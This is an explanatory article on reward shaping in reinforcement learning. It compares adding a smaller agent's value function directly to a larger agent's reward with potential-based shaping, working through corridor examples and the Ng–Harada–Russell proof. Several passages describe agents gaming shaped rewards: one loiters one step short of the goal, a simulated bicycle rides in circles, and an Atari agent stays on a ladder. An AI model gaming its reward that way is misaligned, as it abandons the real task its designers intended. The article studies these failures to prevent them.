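# Using a smaller agent's value function as a reward when training a larger agent

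## Rewards, value functions and the idea of borrowing one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback rather than from correct answers. The agent acts, its environment responds with a new situation and a number (the reward), and a training procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers have used the method for board games, robot arms and, in recent years, the later stages of training language models.

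During training, most agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. An agent that also has a separate rule for choosing actions no longer needs this estimate once training ends. One proposal is to take the value function of a small, trained agent and add it to the reward of a large agent that is just starting to train. This is meant to help the large agent learn faster than it would from the task's reward alone, but it could also lead the agent to learn something other than the task.

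### States, returns and values

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in a state s, which contains everything relevant to what can happen next. It picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to the next state s′. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it picks action a in state s.

The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down:

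G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher value. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Three quantities describe what a policy can expect. The state value is the average return from a state when the policy π chooses every action:

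V(s) = E[G | s₀ = s]

The action value is the same average when the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The advantage is the difference between the two, and measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

All of these belong to a particular policy. If the policy changes, the numbers change, even though the task is the same. The best achievable value, usually written V⋆, is the value of an optimal policy, and it satisfies an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman made famous:

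V⋆(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ E[V⋆(s′)] }

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for the step. Someone who had V⋆, and who knew where each action leads, could behave optimally by looking a single step ahead. This is a large part of the appeal of value functions: they compress a long future into one number per state.

In practice the agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a critic, which is an estimate of V for the policy as it currently stands. After each step the training procedure computes

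δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a little way in the direction of δ. The target contains the critic's own guess about the next state, a trick that goes by the name of bootstrapping.

The critic also helps stabilize the policy's training. Policy gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the return G that followed it, but returns are noisy. To reduce this noise, the update is weighted by G − b(s) instead, where the baseline b(s) depends only on the state. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to one whatever the policy's parameters are, and it reduces the noise if b(s) is close to the typical return from that state. The baseline is usually the critic's V(s), which makes G − V(s) a noisy sample of the advantage.

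### Why rare and late rewards make training slow

A reward is sparse when it is zero in almost every state, and delayed when it arrives long after the actions that earned it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) mentions a robot arm that registers success only after it reaches for an object, grasps it and puts it in the right place. Until the arm first completes all three steps, every attempt earns zero reward, so the learner can't tell better attempts from worse ones.

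*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) uses a chain of N states to show how long an agent can wait for its first reward. The agent starts at the left end, and each episode lasts N − 1 steps. A move to the left always works, while a move to the right works with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise carries the agent left. Only the state at the far right gives a reward, so the agent must go right at every step to reach it. Until then, all its value estimates are zero, so it has no reason to prefer either direction, and the standard exploration rules choose between them at random with equal probability. The expected wait for the first reward is then at least 2^(N−1) − 1 episodes. This lower bound is 524,287 episodes for a chain of 20 states and more than 500 trillion for a chain of 50.

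These exploration rules are the ones most people use. An ε-greedy agent, for example, usually takes the action it currently rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) attribute the waste to random deviations that ignore how uncertain the agent is. The agent keeps retrying actions it has good reason to think inferior and never commits to a long sequence of actions to explore unfamiliar states. It may also settle into familiar behaviour that earns no reward, as *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

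Once the learner finds the reward, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserve the credit. Bootstrapping carries this information backwards slowly. With one-step updates, the first success changes the estimate only for the state just before the goal, and the estimates for earlier states change only on later visits. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, avoids this bias by waiting until the end of the episode and using the whole observed return. But each return is then affected by every chance event along the way, and it takes a great many episodes to average out that randomness.

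### What an already trained agent could supply

A value function assigns a number to every state, including those where the task's reward is zero. In the chain above, an estimate that rises towards the right would distinguish a good step from a bad one immediately, whereas the task's reward distinguishes nothing until the agent has taken N − 1 correct steps. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) suggests more generally that if one value function is quicker to learn than another on the same rewards, the quicker one might speed up learning of the slower one. A small agent's value function is an obvious candidate because the training is already done and evaluating it takes one pass through a small network per step.

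One experiment suggests that borrowing a good value function can speed up learning. Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, trained an agent for 2.5 million steps on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels and a single coin at the end of each, and recorded 1,000 episodes of its play. They then fitted a value function to the recordings without access to the actions or rewards. The last state of each recording got the value 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. New agents that trained on unseen easy levels with these values learned significantly faster than an ordinary agent, both when the values served as a shaping reward and when they replaced the learner's own bootstrapped estimates. However, the experiment covered only one game, with five runs per method, and the demonstrator was a competent player, so it doesn't show what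 a poor value function would do. The total training also includes the demonstrator's 2.5 million steps, unless the demonstrator already existed.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues are more doubtful about the general approach. They argue that learning can remain exponentially slow when a method adds a fixed shaping term, because the original reward still comes at the end of the delay. How much a borrowed value function helps therefore depends on its accuracy, meaning how much of the delayed reward it already accounts for.

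"Smaller" can mean several things here, and they go wrong in different ways. The small agent may have a smaller network, which receives the same states as the large agent's network but has less capacity to tell them apart. It may instead have trained on a simplified version of the task. *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2019) reviews earlier work of this kind, including a method that estimates values for abstract states and one that transfers an agent's policy from a source task. The transfer method needs a mapping from the new task's states and actions to the old ones, and that mapping can also be wrong. Or the small agent may be an earlier checkpoint, a copy of an agent saved partway through training, with the same network and less experience. Bahrpeyma's review also covers a related method in which the value estimate used for shaping keeps improving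 while the learner trains. In what follows, the borrowed value function is frozen, so the large agent's training queries it but never updates it.

No study appears to have varied only the size of the agent that supplies the values while holding the task, algorithm and data fixed. The evidence comes from studies of related kinds of transfer.

Whatever the sense of "smaller", it is easy to misread what the small agent has learned. A critic estimates the return of the policy it trained alongside, which may be far below the best achievable return. The recordings in Edwards and Isbell's method make this visible. A state with ten steps left to the end of a recording gets γ¹⁰, which is 0.35 at a discount of 0.9. Had a clumsier player needed twenty steps from the same spot, the state would have got 0.12. The game is identical in both cases, and the difference lies entirely in the player. (Q-learning,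 a family of methods whose target contains a maximum over the next actions, does aim at the optimal values. It can only get there if the agent has tried the good actions often enough, and a weak agent may well not have.)

### The three-state corridor

A very small example lets us check claims about borrowed values by hand. A corridor has a start S, a middle M and a goal G. At S the agent may stay or move to M. At M it may stay, go back to S or move to G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other reward is 0, and the discount is 0.9. Exploration is easy here because an agent that picks evenly among its available actions reaches G after seven steps on average.

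The optimal values come from applying Bellman's equation backwards from the goal. No reward follows G, so V⋆(G) = 0. At M, moving to G is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Staying or going back can only delay the single reward, so neither is worth more than 0.9, and V⋆(M) = 1. At S, moving to M is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Staying is worth 0.9 × V⋆(S), which is less than V⋆(S), so it cannot be the best action. Hence V⋆(S) = 0.9. These three values are the accurate estimate.

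How well the values guide the agent depends on the discount factor γ. In a similar one-dimensional grid, Murphy observes that with γ = 1 every action in every state has the same optimal value, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't help the agent choose a direction. With γ = 0, only the step into the goal has a nonzero value. With γ = 0.9, the values rise steadily on the way to the goal.

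The misordered estimate assigns 0.9 to S, 0.2 to M and 0 to G, which makes the middle of the corridor look much worse than the start. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the true values for the agent that chooses each of its actions with equal probability.

| State | Accurate estimate | Misordered estimate | True value for the evenly random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
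| M | 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random agent's values solve two equations, V(S) = ½ × 0.9 × (V(S) + V(M)) and V(M) = ⅓ × (1 + 0.9V(M) + 0.9V(S)). They are exact for that agent but lower than the best achievable values. Even so, looking one step ahead with them is enough to find the optimal policy. From S, moving to M is worth 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 and staying is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so moving is better, and at M the step to G is clearly best. Murphy gives the general result, the policy improvement theorem, which says that a policy that acts greedily on the exact values of an older policy is at least as good as the older policy in every state. This is probably the best reason to think that a stronger agent can learn from a weaker one.

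However, the theorem requires exact values, and the misordered estimate is not the exact value function of any fixed policy. Every route from S to the reward passes through M and takes at least one step to reach it, so under any fixed policy V(S) is at most 0.9 times V(M). An estimate with 0.9 at S and 0.2 at M must therefore contain a learning error, of the kind a weak agent might make about a state it had seldom visited. An agent that used this estimate to look one step ahead would value staying at S at 0.81 and moving to M at 0.18, so it would never leave S.

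### Ways to use the borrowed value

Write U(s) for the borrowed value of state s, and w for the mixing weight, the factor that sets how much influence it has. The main options are these:

- A direct bonus adds the borrowed value of the next state to the task reward as it stands, so that the large agent trains on r + wU(s′).
- Potential-based shaping pays for the change in borrowed value, r + w[γU(s′) − U(s)], a form that under standard conditions keeps the optimal policies of the original task.
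- The borrowed value can stay out of the reward altogether and serve as the baseline b(s), or as the starting point for the large agent's own critic.
- A shortened horizon gives the large agent a smaller discount factor and lets the borrowed value stand in for the rewards further off.

Edwards and Isbell replace the bootstrapped estimate with the borrowed value, which then covers everything after the next step. This is the extreme case of a shortened horizon. They warn that the signal may be too strong where the values are wrong, because the learner maximises the estimate directly and can get stuck wherever it is mistakenly high. A similar objection applies to the direct bonus, which most people would try first.

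## Adding the borrowed value directly to the reward

With the direct bonus, the large agent trains on

r + wU(s′)

in place of r, so it gets a signal long before it finds the task's own reward.

The trouble is that U(s′) stands for rewards the agent has yet to earn, and the agent receives it again at every step. Suppose the borrowed value is accurate and a single reward of 1 lies at the end of a path, after T earlier steps. Seen from the start, that reward contributes γ^T to the return. On each of the T earlier steps the agent also collects a bonus for the same reward, and each of these bonuses is worth wγ^(T−1) from the start. The total is

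γ^T + wTγ^(T−1)

so one reward enters the sum T + 1 times, once as itself and T times as a bonus. An agent that dawdles on the way collects more bonuses, and one that can stop in a highly rated state can go on collecting them without ever earning the reward. A builder whose daily wage depends on how nearly finished the house is has little reason to finish it.

### A perfect estimate in the corridor

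In the three-state corridor, the accurate estimate gives 0.9 to S, 1 to M and 0 to G. An agent at M that moves to G earns 1 + w × 0 = 1, and the episode ends. An agent that stays at M earns w × 1 on every step, which adds up to

w + 0.9w + 0.81w + … = w/(1 − 0.9) = 10w

Staying is therefore better than finishing whenever w is above 0.1. At w = 0.2, staying is worth 2 and finishing is worth 1. The best policy under the changed reward is to walk from S to M and stay there, one step short of the goal, which gives a return of zero on the real task.

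Even a perfect value estimate can ruin the task if it is added directly to the reward. The estimate here is the optimal value function, and an agent that used it to look one step ahead would walk straight to G.

Raising the reward at G doesn't help. If the reward were 100, the accurate value of M would also be 100, and both sides of the comparison would grow by the same factor. The threshold in the corridor is 1 − γ, so it depends only on the discount factor. It falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.001 at γ = 0.999, so a weight many people would consider cautious may be too large. Giving the goal a borrowed value also makes little difference. With U(G) = 1, the reward for finishing is 1 + w, and the threshold only rises from 0.1 to 0.11.

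Nor is a better estimate a safer one. The same calculation for the three estimates from the corridor table gives these thresholds for an agent that starts at S:

| Borrowed value | Weight above which the agent never finishes | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | 0.100 | M |
| Misordered estimate | 0.102 | S |
| True value for the evenly random agent | 0.136 | M |

The random agent's values work up to the largest weight because they are lower, which makes the bonus for standing at M smaller. The misordered estimate fails at almost the same weight as the accurate one, but the agent gets stuck at S instead of M.

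### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known practical case of this kind of failure involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance the bicycle and drive it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The circling was a fault of this early reward function, and Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task.

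Later retellings change the story a little. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe an agent that gets "distracted" and rides in a loop to collect the reward forever. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have the bicycle circling the goal instead of the starting point. That difference matters for borrowed values because a bicycle that circles its starting point exploits a reward for progress, whereas one that hovered around the goal would exploit a reward for being in a good place, which is what the direct bonus offers. The 1998 experiment is therefore closely related to the direct bonus, since in both cases the agent can gain reward without finishing the task, but it is not an example of it.

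Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a short chain of states with no discounting, where each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 to every step in the right direction raises the reward for a forward step to 2, while a backward step still gives -1. One step forward and one back now gives a total of 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it would get for reaching the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known shaping faults to bonuses that are not differences in a potential, and so don't cancel out when the agent returns to where it started.

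Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a similar bonus on a 20 by 20 grid, where the agent started in one corner and received a task reward only for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. They added a bonus of 1 for every move to the right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus got worse with training, because it found a cycle that repeatedly earned the bonus and gradually stopped pursuing the goal. This is stronger evidence than the bicycle anecdote, although the bonus again rewarded moves rather than the value of states.

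The same bonus scheme did much less harm in their other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. The bonus rewarded pushes in the direction of the pole's lean. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that getting stuck in a rewarding cycle can be good in this task, since the aim is to keep the episode going. The bonus still changes which policy is best, because a policy that held the pole perfectly upright would be optimal for the task but would earn no bonus.

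### Treating means as ends

Marklund and colleagues arrive at the direct bonus from a different problem, that of learning a reward function from people's choices. People want some things for their own sake (terminal goals) and others only because they lead to something else (instrumental goals). Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. A program that can't tell these motives apart may assign reward to the vegetables themselves, confusing a state's value with its reward.

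Their formal setting has no discount factor. The agent acts forever, and the score of a policy is its average reward per step. Values are then relative to the best achievable average, r⋆. The relative value H(s) is the expected sum, from s onwards under the optimal policy, of each step's reward minus r⋆. A learned reward r̂ confuses reward with value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

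r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + βH(s)

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the learned reward is simply the value function. A direct bonus fits this definition when the borrowed value equals H, and its degree of confusion is then β = w/(1 + w). (The bonus goes to the next state and not the current one, but over an endless run this makes no difference to the average.)

Their main example also has three states in a row. The common state gives no reward, and a move from it to the instrumental goal succeeds only with a small probability ε. Each step at the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1. One more move takes the agent to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward L and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in either of the first two states. The best policy always moves, and its average reward per step is ε(L − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy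 goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

With ε = 1/15 and L = 20, the best average reward is 1.12. The value of the instrumental goal is then 16.8 above that of the common state, and the value of the terminal goal is 18.9 above it. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 per step, but its value is almost as high as that of the terminal goal, which gives 20, because the terminal goal is only one move away. Mixing a little of this value into the reward is enough to make the instrumental goal attractive. Marklund and colleagues derive an exact condition for getting stuck, which here gives a threshold of β = 0.126, or a mixing weight of about 0.14. Above that threshold, the policy that maximises the learned reward is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

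Their central theorem is that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this outcome if L is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and L > 9/β². For β = 0.1, this means a success probability below 1 in 30 and a reward above 900. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. For β = 0.126, the same formula gives a reward threshold above 500, but a reward of 20 was enough.

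The theorem is limited in scope because the degree of confusion is fixed first and the task is then chosen to be sensitive to it. In any single version of the example, a small enough β leaves the best policy unchanged, just as a w below 0.1 does in the corridor. When L is very large, the threshold is close to ε, so the less often the agent can reach the real reward, the less confusion is needed to change the best policy.

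Such confusion can arise even if nobody adds a bonus on purpose. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares two short stretches of behaviour and judges each by the rewards it contains plus the value of the state where it ends. The usual learning method assumes that only the rewards count. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1). With longer stretches, the method recovers a mixture of the reward and the value function.

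They name two properties that make a task sensitive. States with high reward must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to make frequent visits to states with high value but below-average reward. The corridor has both, since G ends the episode and the agent can stay at M indefinitely. To test the first property, suppose that G sends the agent back to S on the next step instead of ending the episode. The accurate values become 3.32 for S, 3.69 for M and 2.99 for G. Staying at M is worth 36.9w, while repeating the loop is worth 3.69 + 33.1w, so the agent abandons the goal only when w is above 0.97. Letting the agent collect the reward repeatedly raises the threshold almost tenfold.

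The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using learned rewards. The agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits Marklund and colleagues' explanation well, since being on the ladder has high value and finishing the level ends the game. However, it is a single observation that they interpreted afterwards, and nobody varied β to see when the behaviour appeared. They also say that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

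### When the direct bonus does no harm

All the failures above depend on the agent adding up bonuses over many steps. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the next step, so it can't gain from collecting the borrowed value repeatedly. In the corridor with w = 0.9, its reward r + 0.9U(s′) is the quantity that a one-step look-ahead compares. With the accurate estimate, the agent walks straight to the goal, even though the weight is nine times the limit that would otherwise apply. However, it relies on the estimate for everything after the next step, and it would still stay at S with the misordered estimate.

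A weight below the threshold also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At w = 0.05, finishing from M is worth 1 and staying is worth only 0.5, while from S moving is worth 0.95 and staying 0.45. But in a real task nobody knows the threshold in advance, and a small weight gives weak guidance. At w = 0.05, the immediate bonus for moving from S to M is only 0.005 larger than the bonus for staying. A learner can also still waste time at M, because staying there is the best option it has seen until it first steps to G and receives the reward. In the corridor an occasional random action soon corrects this, but if the reward were twenty steps beyond M, finding it might take a very long time.

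The remaining option is to reduce w to zero during training, so that the agent ends up with only the task's own reward, whatever the threshold was. This works in the corridor, though not immediately if the agent keeps a single set of value estimates. Suppose the agent trained at w = 0.2 and learned that staying at M is worth 2, and the bonus then disappears. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update lowers that estimate by 1 percent, so the agent needs 69 updates before staying looks worse than finishing.

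*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) describes an existing method that avoids this delay. The agent learns one value function from the task reward and a separate one from the advice, then chooses actions using the first plus the second multiplied by a weight. As the weight falls from 1 to 0, the agent relies increasingly on estimates that never contained the bonus, and in the limit it recovers the optimal policy. The method's weakness is that the weight falls on a fixed schedule, so an agent given bad advice keeps following it until the weight is small enough.

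## Potential-based shaping and why it keeps the optimal policies

The direct bonus fails because the agent keeps every payment it receives for standing in a good state. Potential-based shaping takes each payment back on the next step. It starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. The first term pays the agent for the state it enters, and the second charges it for the state it leaves.

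Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it and let go repeatedly instead of playing. If the potential is 1 while the agent is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 0.9, touching the ball earns 0.9 and letting go earns −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and cancels the reward for touching the ball.

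Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that if F has the form above, the rewards r and r + F have the same optimal policies. The result holds for any transition probabilities and any task reward, provided that the potential is bounded, stays fixed during training and is zero in terminal states. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

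### The proof

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, discounted back to the start, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

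γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends, the first term is zero because the terminal state has a potential of zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the starting state.

Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy is still the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with a conservative force in physics, which is where the word "potential" comes from. The energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends only on the heights at the bottom and the top, whatever the route.

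There is a second way to prove the theorem, which shows what happens to individual actions. Klassen starts from Bellman's equation for the optimal action values:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[r + γ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. The result is

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of {Q⋆(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)}]

This is Bellman's equation for the shaped reward, with Q⋆ − Φ as the action values. With a discount below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal action values under shaping must be Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

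### Whether other bonuses can be safe

The 1999 paper also contains a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only additive form guaranteed to preserve optimality when nothing is known about the task. Other bonuses may still preserve it in particular tasks.

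The direct bonus at a weight of 0.05 is a counterexample to the stronger reading. In the three-state corridor, with the accurate estimate, this bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, yet it isn't a difference in potential. The bonus of 0.045 for staying at S would require Φ(S) = −0.45, and the bonus of 0.05 for staying at M would require Φ(M) = −0.5. Those potentials would give the step from S to M a shaping reward of 0, but its bonus is 0.05, so no Φ fits all three bonuses.

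The converse implies that such a bonus must change the optimal policy in some environment. For example, if the bonus stays the same but the reward at the goal drops from 1 to 0.4, finishing from M is worth 0.4, while staying at M forever is worth 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the agent never finishes. With a potential-based bonus, finishing would still be optimal.

Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the task often doesn't widen the choice of safe shaping rewards. The original converse assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, but most tasks allow far less freedom. In a grid, for example, the agent can only reach neighbouring cells. Jenner and colleagues assume only that, wherever two different next states are possible, different actions might lead to them. For someone who knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are, potential-based shaping is still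 the only additive form that is certain to be safe.

Complete knowledge of the transition probabilities and the optimal actions does help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change of reward that keeps the optimal policies of one particular task. A new reward r̂ does so exactly when there is a function Ψ with

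E[r̂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, where the two sides are equal for the optimal actions of the original task and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal value function under the new reward. In the corridor with a direct bonus of 0.05, the values 0.95 for S, 1 for M and 0 for G pass this test. The two steps towards the goal give equality. Staying at S gives 0.90 against 0.95, staying at M gives 0.95 against 1, and going back gives 0.90 against 1. The difficulty is that the test requires a list of the optimal actions, and anyone who had such a list would have no need to train the agent.

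Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, argue that the potential-based form can be too restrictive in practice. They prove that every non-trivial environment has safe shaping rewards outside the potential-based form they consider. On Montezuma's Revenge, they also tested existing ways of making an exploration bonus safe, including two that convert it into potential-based form. None beat an agent that used the unmodified bonus. Their method corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best. This requires the task's optimal values, which in practice the method estimates with the agent's critics, so its safety depends on how accurate those estimates are. The bonuses rewarded unfamiliar states rather than states with a high borrowed value, so the Montezuma's Revenge result is more a warning about potential-based shaping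 in general than evidence about borrowed values.

### Any borrowed value will do, at any weight

The proof holds for any bounded Φ, regardless of where it came from or whether it is right. Φ can be the small agent's value function, the misordered estimate, or the output of an untrained network. A bad potential may well slow the large agent's learning, but it can't change which policies are optimal.

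The theorem also holds for every mixing weight w, because if U is a potential, so is wU. In the corridor with the accurate estimate, an agent at M that moves to the goal receives 1 − w. An agent that stays at M receives −0.1w on every step, which totals −w over an endless stay. Finishing is therefore better than staying by exactly 1 for every w, as in the original task. At w = 0.2, where the direct bonus made the agent stay forever, finishing is worth 0.8 and staying is worth −0.2. At w = 50, they are worth −49 and −50.

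Shaping preserves these gaps for all policies, not only the optimal ones. Klassen points out that under shaping, any policy's state values and action values are the original ones minus Φ(s). A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum in the original task therefore also falls 0.01 short under shaping. The advantages don't change either, because Φ(s) cancels when the state value is subtracted from the action value.

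This matters because training rarely ends at an exactly optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest for this reason that it may be wise to preserve the order of all policies and not just the identity of the best ones. A bonus can pass the test for optimal policies and fail this stricter one. Take two poor policies in the corridor, both starting at S:

- The loiterer walks to M and stays there forever. Its return on the task is 0.
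- The ditherer stays at S on 99 steps out of 100, on average, but once it does move to M it goes straight on to the goal. Its return on the task is 0.083.

The ditherer is better because it eventually reaches the goal. With a direct bonus of 0.05, however, the loiterer's return is 0.500 and the ditherer's is 0.496, which reverses their order even though the optimal policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by wU(S), so their order doesn't change.

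### The optimal value as the potential

If every potential is safe, the choice between them comes down to how much they help. The ideal candidate is the optimal value function itself. Setting Φ = V⋆ gives an expected shaped reward of

E[r + γV⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

which is the advantage of the action under an optimal policy. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The delayed consequences of an action are all in the reward for that one step.

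The table gives the total reward for each step in the corridor, with w = 1. The last column uses the true values of the agent that chooses evenly among its actions (0.6 for S and 0.73 for M).

| Step | Task reward | Shaped reward, accurate estimate | Shaped reward, evenly random agent's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Stay at S | 0 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| M to G | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
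| Stay at M | 0 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| M back to S | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

With the accurate estimate, an agent that acts optimally gets a shaped reward of zero at every step. This includes the step into the goal, where the shaping term for leaving M is −1 and cancels the task's reward of 1. A mistake immediately gets a negative reward, equal in size to the amount by which it lowers the best achievable return. Going back from M gives −0.19, because the agent needs two extra steps to recover and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

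An agent that maximised only its next reward would therefore choose correctly in every state. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, describe this as shortening the planning horizon to a single step. This shorter horizon is the main reason to want an accurate potential. The sum of shaped rewards differs from the original return only by a constant, so, as they note, maximising it over the full horizon is as hard as the original problem. The problem becomes easier only if the learner can look less far ahead and still choose well.

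The last column uses the exact value function of a weaker agent, here the random one. The same calculation then gives each action's advantage under the weaker agent's policy, and the advantages in each state average to zero over the random agent's choices. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that always picks the action with the largest advantage is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the weaker agent. For an agent that maximises the full return, the optimal policies are still the original ones.

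The perfect case needs two qualifications. The first is that when outcomes depend on chance, a single reward may not show which action is right. Suppose that an attempt to move from S to M succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent at S. The optimal value of S falls to 0.818. A successful attempt now gives a reward of 0.082 and a failed one gives −0.082, which average to zero as they should. But staying at S on purpose also gives −0.082, so after one failed attempt the agent can't tell the right action from the wrong one, and it has to average over several tries.

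Every weight w keeps the optimal policies, but an agent that maximizes just its next reward is reliable only when w is near 1. At w = 2, moving from M to the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1, while staying earns −0.2, so this short-sighted agent would stay. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of all future rewards would still move to the goal, because staying forever earns −2 in total. In the corridor, the short-sighted agent wrongly chooses to stay once w exceeds 1.11.

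V⋆ is unknown before training, but Klassen concludes that a good potential is one that approximates it. Ng, Harada and Russell built their approximations by hand. In one of their grids, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so they estimated V⋆ as minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8. Using a smaller agent's value function replaces this hand-built estimate with one that the smaller agent learned from experience.

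How much an error in the estimate reduces performance depends on how far ahead the learner plans. Sun and colleagues construct a task in which the estimate is wrong by ε and the one-step greedy policy falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to γε/(1 − γ). The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 at a discount of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. The 1999 theorem does not rule out this loss, because it applies to agents that maximise the entire discounted return.

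### What a loop can earn

A common explanation of the theorem, which is true without discounting, is that an agent earns no net shaping reward by going round in a circle. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, a bonus of 3 for every forward step made it rewarding to go back and forth. A potential that rises by 3 per state adds the same bonus but also subtracts 3 for every backward step. Since each step has a reward of −1 before shaping, one step forward and one back give 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

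With discounting, the claim needs correcting. A loop of n steps that starts and ends at s earns

γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s)

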